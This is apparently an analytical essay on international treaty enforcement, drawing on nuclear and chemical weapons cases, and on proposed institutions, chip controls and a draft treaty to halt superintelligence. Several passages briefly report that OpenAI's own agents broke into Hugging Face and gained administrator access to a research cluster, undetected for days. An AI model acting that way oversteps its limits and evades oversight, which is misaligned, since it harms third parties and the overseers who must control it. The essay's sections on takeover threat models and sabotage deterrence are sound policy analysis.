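Suppose a country has 100 equal trading partners, trade in the affected goods is worth 1 with each of them, and joining the treaty costs 20. Without a trade clause, the country gets 100 by staying out and 80 by joining, however many others have joined. With the clause, members and outsiders can't trade these goods with each other, so if k partners are members, staying out is worth 100 − k and joining is worth k − 20.

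| Partners that have joined | Value of staying out | Value of joining | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0 | −80 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 67 | 33 | 47 | 14 |
| 95 | 5 | 75 | 70 |

The clause has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which a state is better off joining once more than 60 partners are in. If a fund covers 15 of the 20, the tipping point falls to just under 53.

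To avoid getting stuck with too few members, the negotiators delayed the protocol's entry into force until it had at least 11 members accounting for two-thirds of world consumption. If trade follows consumption, that corresponds to the third row of the table, which is past the tipping point. Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the threat to restrict trade worked so well that members hardly had to carry it out.

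The protocol also worked when a member was failing to comply. In 1995 Russia said it would miss the following year's deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties limited where Russia could export the chemicals and linked aid to its progress, and Russian production stopped in 2000.

But CFCs were an easy case. Few companies made them, substitutes were on the way, and the health benefits were large enough that acting was in rich countries' own interest. In the example above, if joining cost more than 100, a country would stay out even if all its partners had joined. A government that thinks its survival depends on a weapon may well stay out for the same reason.

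The nuclear version of a trade clause is also weaker. Since 1992, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have generally sold reactors and fuel only to states that accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India had waited 34 years for normal nuclear trade and got it without giving up its weapons.

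### North Korea and Syria

When the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it can cut off technical help and report the state to the UN Security Council. The Council can then impose sanctions, but only if at least nine of its fifteen members vote for them and no permanent member vetoes them (ABP Live, *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council*, 2026, opinion article).

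North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. After threatening to leave in 1993, it agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea never received the promised reactors. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed to have served all but one day of it in 1993.

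The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until the country tested a bomb in October 2006. North Korea has tested five more since. By the end of 2017 the sanctions covered its exports of coal, textiles and seafood and much of its imported oil, but SIPRI estimated that it had around 50 warheads in early 2025. In 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

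In Syria, the threat of force worked quickly. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, the United States prepared air strikes. Russia proposed that Syria surrender its chemical weapons instead, and Syria applied to join the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks. By late June 2014, ships had removed the last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes Syria had declared. The deal offered Bashar al-Assad a way to avoid the strikes and keep power, and Russia, his main protector, wanted him to take it.

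Neither the threat nor the later strikes secured full compliance. UN-backed investigators concluded that Syria used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The United States fired 59 missiles at an air base in response, and bombed three more sites with Britain and France after the Douma attack in 2018. Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate in November 2017. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, none of whom has a veto, suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but this did Assad very little harm. Inspectors got proper access only after rebels overthrew him.

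### Iran's two referrals

The IAEA's board first reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and Russia and China agreed to several rounds of Council sanctions. Together with American and European restrictions on Iranian oil, these helped to produce the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. The relief lasted less than three years, because the United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran had kept to the limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later.

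The second referral has achieved little so far. On 12 June 2025 the board found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. After putting off the next step three times, it voted on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Council. Twenty-three members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The Council discussed Iran on 27 October, but Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

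The 2015 negotiators had foreseen this problem and designed a procedure called snapback. If a party to the deal complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto would restore the sanctions rather than shield the violator. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025. Russia and China replied that the Europeans had no right to use it, and that the resolution behind the deal expired on 18 October 2025, as JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* reports.

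On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American draft to renew the panel of experts on the Iran sanctions, although 11 Security Council members voted for it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). The United States now wants a monitoring panel outside the UN, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Snapback restored the sanctions without giving Russia or China a chance to veto them, but it could not make these two countries, which are among Iran's most important partners, enforce sanctions they consider void.

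Israel and the United States have also tried force, in June 2025 and again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. The June strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. The agency believes more than 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent remains at one site, but it cannot check. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and the United States had met Iran's conditions.

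Iran may also leave the treaty. Members of its parliament have registered ten proposals to withdraw, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*, though the leadership has not decided to.

Earlier attacks had mixed results. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. But after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret weapons programme, as Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer showed in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). It is too early to say which example Iran will follow.

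### Which states respond

These cases make penalties look less effective than they are, because successful threats leave little evidence. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that few states that depended on American trade and protection started weapons programmes after the United States made its threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s. The states that went ahead had little to lose, so the sanctions that governments imposed usually failed.

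This fits most of the nuclear record. South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States and gave up their weapons programmes. North Korea kept its programme; it had little American trade to lose, and China was unwilling to let the North Korean economy collapse. Iran made concessions when Russia and China supported sanctions and has made very few since they stopped.

Libya is a partial exception. After years under American sanctions, it agreed in December 2003 to give up its weapons programmes in return for normal relations. But in 2011 rebels overthrew and killed Muammar Gaddafi with the help of NATO air power. North Korea's foreign ministry said that year that the disarmament deal had been a trick to leave Libya defenceless. Whether or not that was fair, the episode made the next such offer harder to believe.

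No higher authority can protect the most powerful states or impose serious penalties on them. They limit their arsenals only when they expect their rivals to do the same.

### The largest arsenals without limits

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so most of the monitoring ended well before the limits did.

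The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 to review it, and for the third time in a row failed to agree on a final document. They disagreed mainly over a paragraph on Iran. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on improving the reviews.

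The draft had already lost much of its content. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had removed a call for a successor to New START and all expressions of concern about North Korea's weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* says the five recognised nuclear powers had also forced out every commitment to begin disarmament negotiations. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. That may be too gloomy, since reviews also failed in 1980, 1990 and 2005, and the treaty's obligations don't depend on them. The removal of the disarmament commitments is more worrying than the lack of a document, because the nuclear powers promised disarmament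 in exchange for other states forgoing nuclear weapons.

On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Their declaration ends with a two-sentence promise of a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but sets no limits, timetable or monitoring (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Reagan and Gorbachev had used the same words about nuclear war in 1985, and the five recognised nuclear powers repeated them in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

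China has long refused three-way talks on nuclear limits, arguing that the United States and Russia should first make deep cuts because their arsenals are much larger. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* puts China's stockpile at just over 600 warheads and the other two at more than 5,000 each. Even if the United States and Russia halved their stockpiles, each would still have about four times as many warheads as China. The United States replies that a treaty with Russia alone would leave China's arsenal, the fastest-growing of the three, unrestricted. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and American planners worry about having to deter two major nuclear rivals at once.

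Both arguments have some merit. Equal ceilings would either permit a large Chinese build-up or require American and Russian cuts that neither government has offered, while a freeze would make China's inferiority permanent. The three countries could more easily start with steps that don't require agreement on numbers. At Shenzhen, Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism, and since 2009 China and Russia have had an agreement to notify each other of certain missile launches.

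### Deterrence by sabotage

If great powers won't accept limits on AI by treaty, they might restrain each other by threats. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

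Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state whose rival is close to building a dominant AI faces disaster whether the rival controls the system or loses control of it. The state would therefore rather sabotage the project than wait. It could begin by spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil the training of a model, then attack power supplies or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. If each state expects this from the others, none has much reason to try to build a dominant AI. They think this situation already exists, because data centres are vulnerable, and that governments should make it more stable.

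The earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5 for racing alone and 3 for joint restraint, shows roughly how reliable sabotage must be to deter a bid for dominance. If a rival sabotages the bid with probability q and a failed bid is worth 1, the bid is worth 5 − 4q on average, so restraint is better once q is above a half. If dominance is worth 50 instead of 5, the rival must succeed about 96 per cent of the time. The more decisive a lead in AI would be, the more reliable sabotage has to be, unless the punishment for a failed bid goes well beyond the loss of the project.

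That makes detection very important. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies counting chips and data centres could miss an advance in algorithms or mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the largest projects need enormous data centres and many employees, and that their security is too weak to keep out a determined intelligence service. The Hugging Face incident gives their reply some support, since OpenAI's own agents obtained administrator access to one of its research clusters. It also supports Arnold, because OpenAI took days to connect the attack with its own agents, and an outside government would have had even less evidence.

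It is also difficult to decide where the red line should be. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in many small steps, and a state might not know which of them its rival would punish. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the line must be clear and early enough to leave time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing it at AI research done without people, since progress might then become too fast for outsiders to stop. They add that deterrence can work even if the line is somewhat vague, as it did in the Cold War. But companies are automating their research gradually, so two governments could honestly disagree about whether one of them had crossed the line.

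Sabotage could also start a war. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND warn that threats against data centres could encourage preventive attacks between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to agree in advance on how they would escalate, and to build data centres far from cities. They also argue that a state facing a rival's domination would consider sabotage even if no one had written a doctrine for it. This is probably true, but it shows only that the danger exists, not that the threat would keep the peace.

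The attacks on Iran's nuclear programme are the nearest precedent. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. The bombing in 2025 did much more damage, but it also ended the inspections that outsiders had relied on to track the uranium. Unlike the United States and China, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

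If states relied on the threat of sabotage instead of a treaty, they would still need much of what a treaty provides, including an agreed limit and a way to detect violations. Washington and Beijing could try to settle both through their new channel on AI. The threat would be more useful for enforcing such an agreement than for replacing it, because no permanent member of the Security Council could veto sabotage.

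## Institutions and treaties proposed for advanced AI

Threats of sabotage could help enforce an agreement on AI, but governments would first have to write one and decide who should run it. Proposals differ mainly in the job they give to an international body, which could assess the science, set standards, inspect developers, respond to emergencies, do research, share the benefits of AI, or restrict who may build the most advanced systems.

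In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues grouped most of these jobs into four model institutions. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos used seven models in their review of 47 proposals for new AI institutions, written for the Legal Priorities Project. The two lists overlap heavily, and nearly every model is copied from an organisation in another field.

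| Job | Four-model list | Seven-model list | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus-building | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Set standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Political consensus-building and norm-setting; coordination of policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Inspect | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Enforcement of standards or restrictions | International Atomic Energy Agency |
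| Restrict | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| Respond to emergencies | None | Stabilisation and emergency response | World Health Organization |
| Do joint research | AI Safety Project | International joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory |
| Share benefits | Frontier AI Collaborative | Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance |

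Ho and colleagues propose no model for emergencies, which looks like a gap after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, even though both companies are based in the United States. If the developer had been in China, no international body would have had the job of linking the break-in to its agents.

### A scientific panel

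A scientific panel would regularly review the published research and report on what AI can do and how dangerous it is, without telling governments what to do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has worked this way since 1988. Its 195 member governments approve the summary of each report line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown. Almost any state could join a similar panel for AI, since membership commits it to very little. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio already leads an international report on AI safety, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to set up a 40-member panel.

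Such a panel could help most where governments race because they underestimate the danger, since a report that their own experts helped write might change their minds.

But Ho and colleagues warn that there is little research on advanced AI to review and that governments may politicise the panel's work. Companies also keep much of the best evidence to themselves. The climate panel is also slow. It finished its fifth assessment in 2014 and its sixth in 2023, while OpenAI went from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in four years. Nor does agreement about a danger guarantee restraint. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60 per cent since the climate panel's first report in 1990.

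### An agency that certifies national regulators

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Members would agree on minimum standards, and each country's own regulator would license and inspect its companies. The organisation would audit the regulators and certify the countries whose rules and enforcement were good enough. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Any country could belong, and foreign inspectors would seldom need to enter a company's laboratory.

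Aviation shows how certification can work. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national regulators but can't punish them, so other countries do. In January 2014 the United States downgraded India for failing to meet the organization's standards, and Indian airlines could not add flights to the United States until India regained its rating in April 2015.

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes an agency that would monitor companies and data centres directly, as the IAEA monitors nuclear plants. It would also promote research and help poorer countries use AI. Belfield sees his agency and Trager's as two ends of a spectrum. His agency would grow out of the safety institutes that several governments have set up to test AI models. The institutes would test the same models, compare methods and turn the best ones into common standards,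 which governments would adopt at AI summits. The agency would later check whether companies kept their published promises, and finally try out visits to data centres.

The IAEA adopted its model inspection agreement about thirteen years after its founding. At that pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would adopt its own in 2040. Belfield also expects that the agency would have to start without China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at American chip controls and Western fears of spying. When he wrote, the United States still required developers to report their largest training runs, under an order that has since been revoked.

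Certification is also weak against the countries that matter most. An auditor can tell whether a regulator inspects companies but may not notice a secret project that the regulator's own government is running. The trade penalty would deter a small country far more than the United States or China, partly because few governments could do without American software.

### A joint laboratory

CERN exists because particle accelerators became too expensive for any one European country. Twelve states founded it in 1954. Members pay according to their national income and have one vote each. The convention bans military work and requires the laboratory to share its results.

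People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for two different projects. Ho and colleagues use it to mean a laboratory that does only safety research. It would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models. Its membership could be very broad. But companies might refuse to share their models, and the laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies whose systems most need their attention.

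The other project would train the most advanced models itself. Belfield sets out the cost argument for it. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2, and another jump of that size by 2030 would need tens of millions of chips, about five gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars. This argument has weakened since 2024 because the largest technology companies now spend on that scale without pooling their money with governments.

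Rivals can share a particle accelerator like CERN's because it has little military value. Belfield concludes that the United States and China neither could nor should build frontier AI together, given its military uses and the risk of theft. Even CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. A joint AI laboratory would reduce the danger only if somebody also stopped other people from building the same technology elsewhere, a task that CERN never had.

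### A non-proliferation agreement for chips

Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the AI agency had found to be following its standards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly uses access to nuclear material to reward good conduct.

The agreement could start with five members: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The Nuclear Suppliers Group must monitor between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on its list, whereas one to three companies control many of the steps in making advanced chips. The rules would not affect ordinary electronics, because only about one chip in 400,000 is an advanced chip.

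Members would begin by giving every advanced chip an identity number and recording its sales. Reports from Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC would be enough to start the register. Auditors would then make random checks, and the last recorded holder of a missing chip would be responsible for it. Later chips would include built-in controls. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the agency only as the last step. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country couldn't protect itself for long by stockpiling them.

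How well the threat works depends on how much a country needs foreign chips. Suppose the chips are worth 30 a year to it and accepting inspections costs it 20, so joining leaves it with 10. If it can replace a fraction h of the foreign chips with its own, staying out is worth 30h. It gains by joining only if 30h is less than 10, so h must be below a third.

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy many AI chips and make none, so they would probably join, though Belfield expects them to resent it. China is building its own chip industry, and withholding chips gives it more reason to continue. Belfield accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling, domestic chip production and training methods that need less hardware, and that poorer countries might call it unfair, as many call the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He replies that American export controls already have the same effects,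 and that his agreement would at least offer China a legal way to get the chips.

That reply assumed that the controls would last. President Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China for a share of the revenue made payment another way to get advanced chips, and a country that can pay for access has less reason to accept inspectors.

### An allied project

Belfield also suggests that the United States build frontier AI with the leading Western companies and its allies, including Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and several members of the European Union. His model is the F-35 fighter, for which partner countries shared the cost and received access according to their contributions, though the program ran late and over budget.

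The data centres would be in the United States, protected by its security services. The US government would make the final decisions after consulting its partners, whose main leverage would be the threat to leave and take their chips, machinery or researchers with them. The partners would start with one pilot system. If that went well, they would build larger ones and absorb the remaining private projects, partly by arranging for chip-makers to supply the joint project first. They could then negotiate limits with rival states.

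He compares this project with one run by a company and one run by a single government. He ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a hostile race, second for security and last for feasibility. These are his own judgements, and the project's advantages matter little if it never starts. The United States has since imposed tariffs on nearly all of the proposed partners, which has probably made the project harder to start.

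The safety argument for an alliance is that the allies' combined lead would let them take their time, and that a rival would fear a surprise attack less if Washington had to consult partners first. But in the version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model where teams know each other's capabilities, an alliance that doubled both the leader's lead and the hostility between teams would leave safety unchanged. China could easily see a project that united nearly all the makers of advanced chips as an attempt to keep it behind permanently.

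More partners also mean more people who could leak secrets. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, had joined the American project as part of the British team. Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level that would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a hostile government would require the fourth or fifth level. Staff might have to accept intrusive vetting, travel limits and windowless offices, and many would probably leave. The project would also still be building the systems that many people consider too dangerous to build.

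### A draft treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It contains the text of a treaty that would halt the development of superintelligence worldwide, and defines superintelligence as AI whose superhuman abilities would be enough for it to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The researchers would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so their treaty limits the computation used in each training run.

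| Training run | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | GPT-2, about 2 × 10^21 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve; developers may use only listed methods | GPT-3, about 3 × 10^23 |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exemptions for safe uses such as medicine | DeepSeek-V3, about 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited, with the same possible exemptions | Major upgrades to existing models |

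The upper limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the upper limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but couldn't improve them much.

#### Chips and research

Within 120 days, each government would have to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and place it in a declared site under inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres would stay where they are, but smaller groups of chips might have to move into shared buildings. Governments would update their lists every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Factories that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

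The limit on chips supports the limit on training, because sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find data centres of 10,000 H100s or more fairly easily. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect anything below 100, including the smallest illegal clusters, to be quite difficult to find.

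Better algorithms would soon undo these limits. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, it falls to a hundredth in about 4.2 years. After that, a week of training on 16 unmonitored chips could achieve what a training run at the upper limit achieves today. The treaty therefore also prohibits or requires supervision of research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars, could continue.

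To check this, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, watch where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that monitoring them seems manageable. But they also estimate that around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and that millions have basic technical knowledge. A small group with a new idea and ordinary computers would be very hard to find.

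#### Who decides and how states join

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others and would act only by consensus. A technical body would run the system from day to day, but any council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. By comparison, adding the novichoks to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists took 27 months.

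The draft treaty's weak point is its rule for challenge inspections. A government would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the council had agreed to the inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. In practice, the two countries would rely more on their own intelligence services than on the treaty's inspectors to monitor each other.

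States could impose sanctions on violators and, as a last resort, use cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military strikes. They could take the same measures against countries outside the treaty. A government that attacked would have to explain its reasons publicly and state when it would stop, and it could not keep territory or try to overthrow the other government.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for a halt does not yet exist. They suggest that states start with measures to build confidence and share information, and add restrictions as their leaders grow more worried. The United States and China would lead, and other states would join to get protection and access to chips, or to avoid sanctions. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without being a member, as it already does for its nuclear plants. The halt would last until researchers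 had a long record of solving the alignment problem, and perhaps until governments had also dealt with unemployment and misuse.

#### The case for the treaty and the objections

Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, and Scher and colleagues say no other industry would accept a risk close to that. They think that if only the United States paused AI development, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore argue that a halt must be global. It must also come early, in their view, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one.

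That last point may already count against the draft. In August 2025 the draft said that existing models weren't obviously able to advance AI research much by themselves. Developers now report that their models do a substantial share of that research. A ban on larger training runs also wouldn't have shut down the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were using abilities they already had. An agreement signed today would need limits on running models, which the draft acknowledges would be more invasive.

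Others may doubt that the treaty could stop a government that openly broke it. At the speed the draft assumes for each chip, a government with 100,000 H100s that expelled the inspectors could complete a run ten times the upper limit in little more than a day, and one a thousand times the limit in about four months. Whether sanctions or threats could work in time therefore depends on how much computation superintelligence needs, which nobody knows. Scher and colleagues considered having states scrap their AI chips and the factories that make them, so that a state that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that this would cost too much, and trusted that good monitoring and determined enforcement would be enough.

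The halt would also delay whatever good superintelligence might do, and a 10 per cent risk doesn't by itself justify a delay of decades. Suppose that success now is worth 1, continuing as we are is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −D. Going ahead with a 10 per cent risk is then worth 0.9 − 0.1D. If each year of delay loses 1 per cent of the value of success, success after 20 years is worth 0.99^20, or about 0.82. A 20-year halt that removed all the risk would be better if D were above roughly 0.8, so a catastrophe about as bad as success is good would be enough to justify it. If the halt only cut the risk to 5 per cent, and delay reduced the harm of a catastrophe at the same rate as the value of success, D would have to be above about 2.

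Most people would probably say that everyone dying would be worse than the losses from delaying superintelligence. But someone who expects superintelligence to save millions of lives a year, or who doubts that 20 years of research would reduce the risk much, could reasonably disagree. The paper replies that people would keep today's models and could still build specialised ones. They would therefore lose less from the delay, though officials might struggle to tell a specialised system for scientific discovery from a general one.

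The treaty would also give power to two governments, since a French hospital that wanted to train a fairly large model might need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who could see its code and data. The council that judged complaints would consist of the states best able to abuse the system, whereas the IAEA's board has 35 members. Scher and colleagues concede that their measures could help authoritarian governments, but argue that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people could end up controlling an obedient superintelligence. This reply is strong if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it, but if it is distant or impossible, the world would have accepted the surveillance unnecessarily.

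### One central body or many

The draft treaty gives almost every decision to one institution. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instead predicts and broadly supports a regime complex, a set of overlapping bodies with none in charge. Climate policy is already organized this way, with its treaties, scientific panel, funds, development banks and alliances of cities.

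The paper gives three reasons why this suits AI. First, assessing the science, sharing the technology and limiting its military uses are different tasks that call for different organisations. Second, each organisation can choose its own members, so a few governments can move ahead without waiting for the rest, and companies can take part where they are useful. Third, governments can begin with declarations and standards without first spending years on a treaty.

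Speed is therefore the main advantage of having many bodies, at least at the start. A single body with real powers might act faster once it existed, as the 30-day emergency changes in the draft treaty suggest. Coverage is harder to compare, because several small groups can each go further than a universal body could but may duplicate some work and leave other work undone.

The clearest disadvantage of having several bodies is forum shopping, in which a government that dislikes one body's rules promotes a friendlier one. The Carnegie Endowment warns that this is especially common between rivals such as the United States and China, and cites the governance of cyberspace as a cautionary example. A single body would make forum shopping harder, but the same rivals would then fight for control of it. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp concluded in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance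 be Centralised?* (2020) that a well-designed central body could do better than many separate ones, but that getting stuck with a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation.

Having several institutions protects against the failure of any one of them for some jobs but not others. If three scientific panels each have a 50 per cent chance of missing a new danger, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 12.5 per cent of the time. But if three groups of countries each control part of the chip supply, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of preventing leaks, the chance that none of them leaks is about 73 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

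The usual argument for a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no single body in charge, is that if one institution fails, another may succeed. This works for science, safety research and help for poorer countries, where one success is enough, so these tasks can be left to many organisations. The argument is weakest for the dangers that most worry people about advanced AI, because restrictions on chips or training work only if every body involved succeeds, and each extra body is another possible point of failure. Such restrictions need common rules and a shared list of who holds what, even if several governments enforce them.

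### What the nuclear comparison can and can't teach

Belfield's agency and chip agreement and the draft treaty all borrow heavily from nuclear weapons governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Commonly cited similarities are that both technologies began with scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, matter greatly to the balance of power and could cause global harm. Both also depend on scarce inputs that inspectors can count, namely enriched uranium or plutonium for nuclear weapons and advanced chips for AI.

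The comparison with nuclear weapons no longer holds once a developer has trained a model. Every new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, so controlling the material limits the number of bombs. A trained model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it for almost nothing. Chips also give off no radiation to help inspectors find them. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the beginning. AI is useful in so many trades that strict limits would prevent much more beneficial use, and it changes faster than treaties do.

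Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the two differ, because the comparison offers ideas about deterrence, shows which methods are likely to fail with AI, and shows that governments once took very ambitious plans seriously. This is fair, but she reviewed only works that try to draw lessons from nuclear technology, so she was unlikely to find the comparison pointless.

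In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. In one of the reviewed studies, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as a scheme to make the American lead permanent. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. On that view, China is unlikely to accept an AI agreement while it is behind, unless the agreement also binds the leading country. The draft treaty would bind the leading country, but the chip agreement and the allied project would not in their early stages.

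Another study in the review, by Toby Ord, found that spies passed the Manhattan Project's secrets to the Soviet Union despite extreme security. Ord concludes that a country shouldn't put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give it a long lead at the end.

Alarm alone was not enough to secure international agreement on nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan failed within a few years of Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968. This history weakens a common objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which is that AI has had no Hiroshima to convince governments of the danger.

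## Universal surveillance, world government and their alternatives

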